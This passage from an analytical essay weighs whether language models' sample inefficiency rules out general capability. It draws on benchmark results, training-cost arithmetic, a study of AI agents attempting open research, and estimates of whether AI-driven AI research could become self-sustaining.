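It is unclear which skill was missing in March. In its title, *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* attributes the scores to perception rather than planning. The foundation argues that perception was not the obstacle, because Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game when given a harness that researchers had designed with a few public games in mind. The harness did not help on another game, where the model scored 0 with or without it.

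Astra's results are strong evidence that a trained model can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game from no more experience than a person needs. They do not show how much of that ability depends on practice with similar games. A developer could find out by training two models that differ only in whether their training data includes games and grid puzzles, then comparing their scores.

### Learning within a prompt and in the weights

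Astra's weights do not change during a game, so everything it learns is in its prompt and activations. With the Standard harness, some of this is visible in the notes, where the model invented a shorthand for the rules. One note reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" and records moves for two of the coloured mechanisms. If the notes are gone, the model has to relearn the game from the beginning, whereas a person who comes back a week later will remember at least some of the rules.

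A prompt also has limited room. Each picture of the game has 4,096 cells, so at one token per cell, a 256,000-token prompt could hold about 62 pictures. This is why notes and compaction matter so much in these games. Training the weights avoids the problem because what the model learns is permanent and takes up no space in the prompt, but training usually needs many examples.

A model's ability to learn quickly from its prompt depends on what training has put into its weights, and Frank noted in 2023 that this ability seemed to emerge only with very large amounts of training data. Byrnes's 2020 complaint was about slow learning in the weights, so the ARC-AGI-3 scores do not refute it. They do show that a model that learns slowly during training can still adapt quickly to a new task afterwards.

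However, the games are short (successful human attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes), and a model can keep the few rules it discovers in its notes. They therefore don't show how much data a model needs to learn a subject that takes a person weeks. Byrnes's proposed experiment with linear algebra would test this if the developer also counted how much the model and a human student each had to read.

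## When a high cost amounts to an inability

Language models need far more data than people to learn something in their weights, and far more computation than ordinary programs to multiply or search. People who conclude from this that language models cannot become generally capable need a further premise, which they often leave unstated.

### The missing premise

Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

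1. Transformers learn or carry out some skill at a much higher cost than people or other programs do.
2. A generally capable system needs that skill.
3. Nobody can give a transformer-based system the skill with the data, computing power and tools available.
4. Therefore, systems built on transformers cannot become generally capable.

Most experiments on transformers concern premise 1, but the conclusion depends just as much on premise 3. Exact multiplication meets premise 1 but fails premise 3, because a model can call a calculator. Strong chess in a single pass per move also fails premise 3. Ruoss and colleagues' transformer learned from about 8,864 days of computer search, which is a lot for one game but affordable for a large company.

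Kim and colleagues cite growth rates of fourfold a year for training computation and 3 per cent a year for web text. At those rates, computation would grow a millionfold in ten years, but text would take 78 years to grow tenfold. A shortage of data is therefore a better reason to accept premise 3 than a shortage of computing power.

How fast the required computation grows with the problem also matters. If a method needs a thousand times too much computation at every problem size, five years of fourfold annual growth in available computation are enough. If each additional step in a problem multiplies the required computation by ten, the same five years allow only three more steps. A claim of inability is strongest in the second case, provided that no shortcut or outside program can do the work.

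### Sharing the cost of training

The main objection to the argument is that a company pays for training once and can use the result many times. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel imagines a person who has to read all the public code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, before becoming a competent developer. Nobody would train such a person, because the preparation would take up much of a working life and the person could then handle only one project at a time. A company can train a model on many chips at once and run as many copies as it has customers for, so it can afford extremely wasteful training.

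Suppose it costs $50 million to train a model in one new skill. The table shows how much this adds to the price of each use.

| Number of uses | Training cost per use |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | $50,000 |
| 100,000 | $500 |
| 10 million | $5 |
| 1 billion | $0.05 |

If a person charges $20 for the task and the trained model costs $2 to run, each use saves $18. The company recovers its $50 million after

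50,000,000 / (20 − 2) ≈ 2.8 million uses

A training method that needed a tenth of the data and a tenth of the money would lower the break-even point to about 280,000 uses. Sample efficiency therefore affects which skills are worth training. Even the less efficient method pays for itself on routine customer emails, but neither method does on repairs to a machine of which only 300 exist.

Learning 10,000 rare, specialised skills at $50 million each would cost $500 billion, although the total would be lower if learning one skill made related ones cheaper. If a skill goes out of date every year, its cost also has to be recovered within the year.

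Patel thinks companies can train models for common office tasks without matching human sample efficiency, and sees the companies' growing revenue as a sign of how valuable this is. He is more doubtful about jobs that regularly involve unfamiliar problems. He counts software engineering among them, and would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026.

Training stops being profitable at the break-even point, but it can still be possible beyond it. A government, for example, might pay $50,000 per use for something it badly needs.

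### Where money does not buy enough examples

The argument from inefficiency is stronger for tasks that have few examples, no reliable check of success, or knowledge that changes on the job.

Examples may be scarce because they are private. Therapists rarely record their sessions, and companies negotiate mergers confidentially. A developer could pay people to make recordings or act out similar situations. But if an event has happened only twice, a developer can't get a thousand records of it at any price.

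Reinforcement learning needs a reliable way to score each attempt. A computer can score a program or a formal proof within seconds. Finding out whether a research direction was worth pursuing may take years, and experts may still disagree.

A need for many examples is hardest to overcome when the knowledge keeps changing. If a company revises its procedures every month and handles 50 relevant cases between revisions, a method that needs 5,000 cases cannot keep up, however much its developer spends, because the company will not produce that many cases before the next revision. The developer could pool cases from 100 companies, but only if all of them had made the same change and agreed to share their records.

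A model might avoid this limit by learning from its prompt instead of its weights, as GPT-6 Astra did in the short games of ARC-AGI-3. However, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were no better at a complex board game after 30 attempts, even though they could keep notes on what they had learned. All three models are older than Astra, so the result may not apply to the best systems of late 2026.

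### Definition and fact

Some sceptics define general intelligence as requiring human-level data efficiency, which makes premise 2 true by definition. By this standard, a system that could do every existing job would not count as generally intelligent, however useful or dangerous it was, if it had learned each job from a thousand times as many examples as a person needs.

Such a definition is reasonable because when people say that someone has a skill, they usually assume she can adapt if circumstances change. A system that can handle only the conditions it trained on has less than what people usually mean by a skill.

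But whether a system can adapt is a factual question that can be tested without measuring how the system learned. A model may adapt through its prompt, an outside program or overnight retraining. Human-level data efficiency would probably be enough for general capability, since a model can read far more than any person, but that does not make it necessary. The rest of this section covers what inefficient learners can do.

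### Hard problems with checkable answers

FrontierMath is a collection of difficult mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI uses to test models. Each problem has a definite answer, so a program can mark the responses. The hardest level, Tier 4, contains research-level problems.

According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best model solved about 5 per cent of the original 50 Tier 4 problems when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 problems. It then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch declared the tier too easy to be informative.

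The two scores come from different sets of problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes the correction of errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. Those errors can explain only a small part of the rise. Even if they had made 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems impossible to get right, a score of 5 per cent on the whole set would mean about 9 per cent on the rest.

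Astra's result is strong evidence against premise 3 for this kind of mathematics. It shows that a system can learn inefficiently and still solve new problems at a level few people reach. However, mathematics is a favourable subject, because it has a large written literature and developers can produce practice problems whose answers a computer can check. The individual problems were new, but the general type of work was probably familiar from training. The score also does not measure how much data and computation the skill required, so it does not affect premise 1.

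It is also unclear how far the result applies to transformers themselves, because outsiders know only part of the architecture of closed models like Astra and only some of the tools and hidden reasoning these models use. This uncertainty doesn't affect the broader question of what AI systems can do, but it matters for Byrnes's narrower claim about specific architectures such as GPT-like transformers.

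Low scores have been a poor guide to what models will be unable to do later. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that within months, models now master tests that were meant to stay difficult for years.

### Open research questions

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents, which are language models that use tools to work through long tasks, on research that has no answer key. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and asked an agent to write its own paper on it. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect changes in the character of the data fed to a model for tables. The original papers' authors then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for a conference.

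Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing power for experiments and full internet access. The agents did all the engineering themselves. They surveyed the literature, repaired faults on rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents began well, with ideas similar to those the authors had first tried, but abandoned the more ambitious ones after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours. It had 110 hours left but never tried a new approach, and it wrote a paper arguing for a negative result.

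Both agents could also ask AI reviewers for feedback. These reviewers found many of the faults that human experts later pointed out, and the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft. The agents mostly responded by qualifying and narrowing their claims. Each left more than half of its $3,000 budget unspent, so more money would probably not have fixed the papers.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on tables with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software. That agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, but it made many of the same mistakes and its paper contributed nothing new.

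The study is small. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some core team members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. They have published the reviews and the logs they are free to release, so that others can check their interpretation. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had deliberately limited the model's ability to do advanced AI research.

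A new FrontierMath problem is unfamiliar to a model, but the mathematician who wrote it has already decided what counts as an answer. The research agents were given an open question, and had to decide what evidence would settle it and when a failed approach was worth retrying. Their failures fit the view that models do badly where good examples and reliable checks are scarce. But the study did not vary the training data, so it cannot show that inefficient learning was the cause. Developers may not have trained the models much on this kind of work.

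If such training took 10,000 attempts at $3,000 each, the attempts would cost about $30 million. If an expert took two days to review each paper, the reviews would take 20,000 working days, or about 80 years of one person's work. A large company could pay for that, but nobody knows whether 10,000 attempts would be enough, or whether the resulting judgement would carry over to other subjects.

AI reviewers could make the training much cheaper, since they recognised that both papers were poor. However, the experiment does not show whether they can recognise good research, because neither paper was good.

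Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives similar evidence. It describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce its results. Models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had mastered the test fifteen months later. Yet Anthropic still finds large gaps in Claude's performance when choosing goals requires judgement, in both engineering and research.

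### Automating the search for a better learner

According to Patel, AI companies hope to deal with work they cannot train for in advance by first automating AI research, then having the automated researchers solve the problem of sample efficiency. If this works, premise 3 fails indirectly. A company would only have to pay to train one expensive skill, AI research, and that skill would make the others affordable.

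Some of this research is well suited to automation. Kim and colleagues measured how well different methods learn from the same 200 million tokens, and an agent could run the same test on thousands of variations. It is harder to check whether a method that performs best at this scale would still do so in a very large model, or would help a model learn a job from a few weeks' experience.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) expect AI to help most with improvements that are cheap to verify, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new architectures, which are expensive to test. But they suggest that a narrow system built to raise benchmark scores might come across a highly sample-efficient algorithm that lets models update their weights while in use.

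Anthropic and OpenAI have published measurements of how much of their own research AI does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes Anthropic's index, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, where Claude "leads", it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26 per cent of its AI research and development at this level in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above; at AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. None of the measured work had reached AL5.

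OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has built an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. People still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote, and people still set the research priorities. OpenAI aims to have a more capable system, an automated AI researcher, by March 2028.

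These figures measure activity, and research may not speed up by nearly as much. If AI makes half of a project ten times faster and the other half stays the same, the whole project goes only 1.8 times faster. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude produced more code, the time people needed to review it became the new constraint.

The companies also choose what to measure and publish. Anthropic based its index on internal records such as workplace messages, and acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes the available evidence as insufficient for forecasting automated AI research, and nearly all of it as dependent on patchy, voluntary disclosures. Checks may improve, because Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access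 comparable to that of its employees, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

### When the feedback would sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues use three quantities to calculate how strong the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or computing power.

The first is how much research effort it takes to improve algorithms. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, so reaching the same capability takes a third as much computation as it did the year before. Research effort, which combines staff and computing power for experiments, has also roughly tripled each year. On these figures, effort has to grow as fast as efficiency to keep progress at a constant rate, because improvements get harder to find.

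The second is how much a model's capabilities rise when algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They estimate that a 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's score.

The third is how much each additional point raises research effort. The threshold follows from the other two. If a 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points, those 0.065 points must add at least 1 per cent to research effort. For one full point, this is

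1 / 0.065 ≈ 15 per cent

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower and came out in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was still uncertain. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, this is

4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 9 per cent per point

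which is below the threshold. To reach it, the same 16 points would have had to raise research productivity about tenfold.

The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say themselves. The *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from surveys of this kind. METR also warns that AI could speed up research considerably before fully automating it.

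However, 9 per cent is an average over a period in which the effect was growing. If the second of the two doublings that make up the fourfold gain came entirely within the last five points, each of those points added 15 per cent, which is the threshold. This timing is hypothetical, but it shows that the average is a poor guide to the current effect. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining, but that it appears to be getting stronger and could cross the threshold in the near future.

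Even then, progress might speed up only in the narrow abilities that feed back into AI research most directly, such as optimising code and solving well-defined problems. A lack of data could still hold back broader abilities, and the acceleration could also stall if one part of the research stayed slow. For example, if the software that runs a model already uses half of the hardware's capacity, automated researchers can at most double its speed.

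Better algorithms may also need more computing power before they help. Cunningham and colleagues cite Gundlach and colleagues, who found that past improvements helped large models much more than small ones. If that continues, an automated researcher might discover a better learning method before its owner can afford the computing power to use it.

Beren Millidge, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, holds a view of past progress close to Patel's. He argues that most algorithmic progress has been progress in data, such as better filtering of text and better training tasks. If Millidge is right, automated researchers may succeed mainly by producing better data more cheaply. Each new skill would then cost less to train, but models would still need far more examples than people do.
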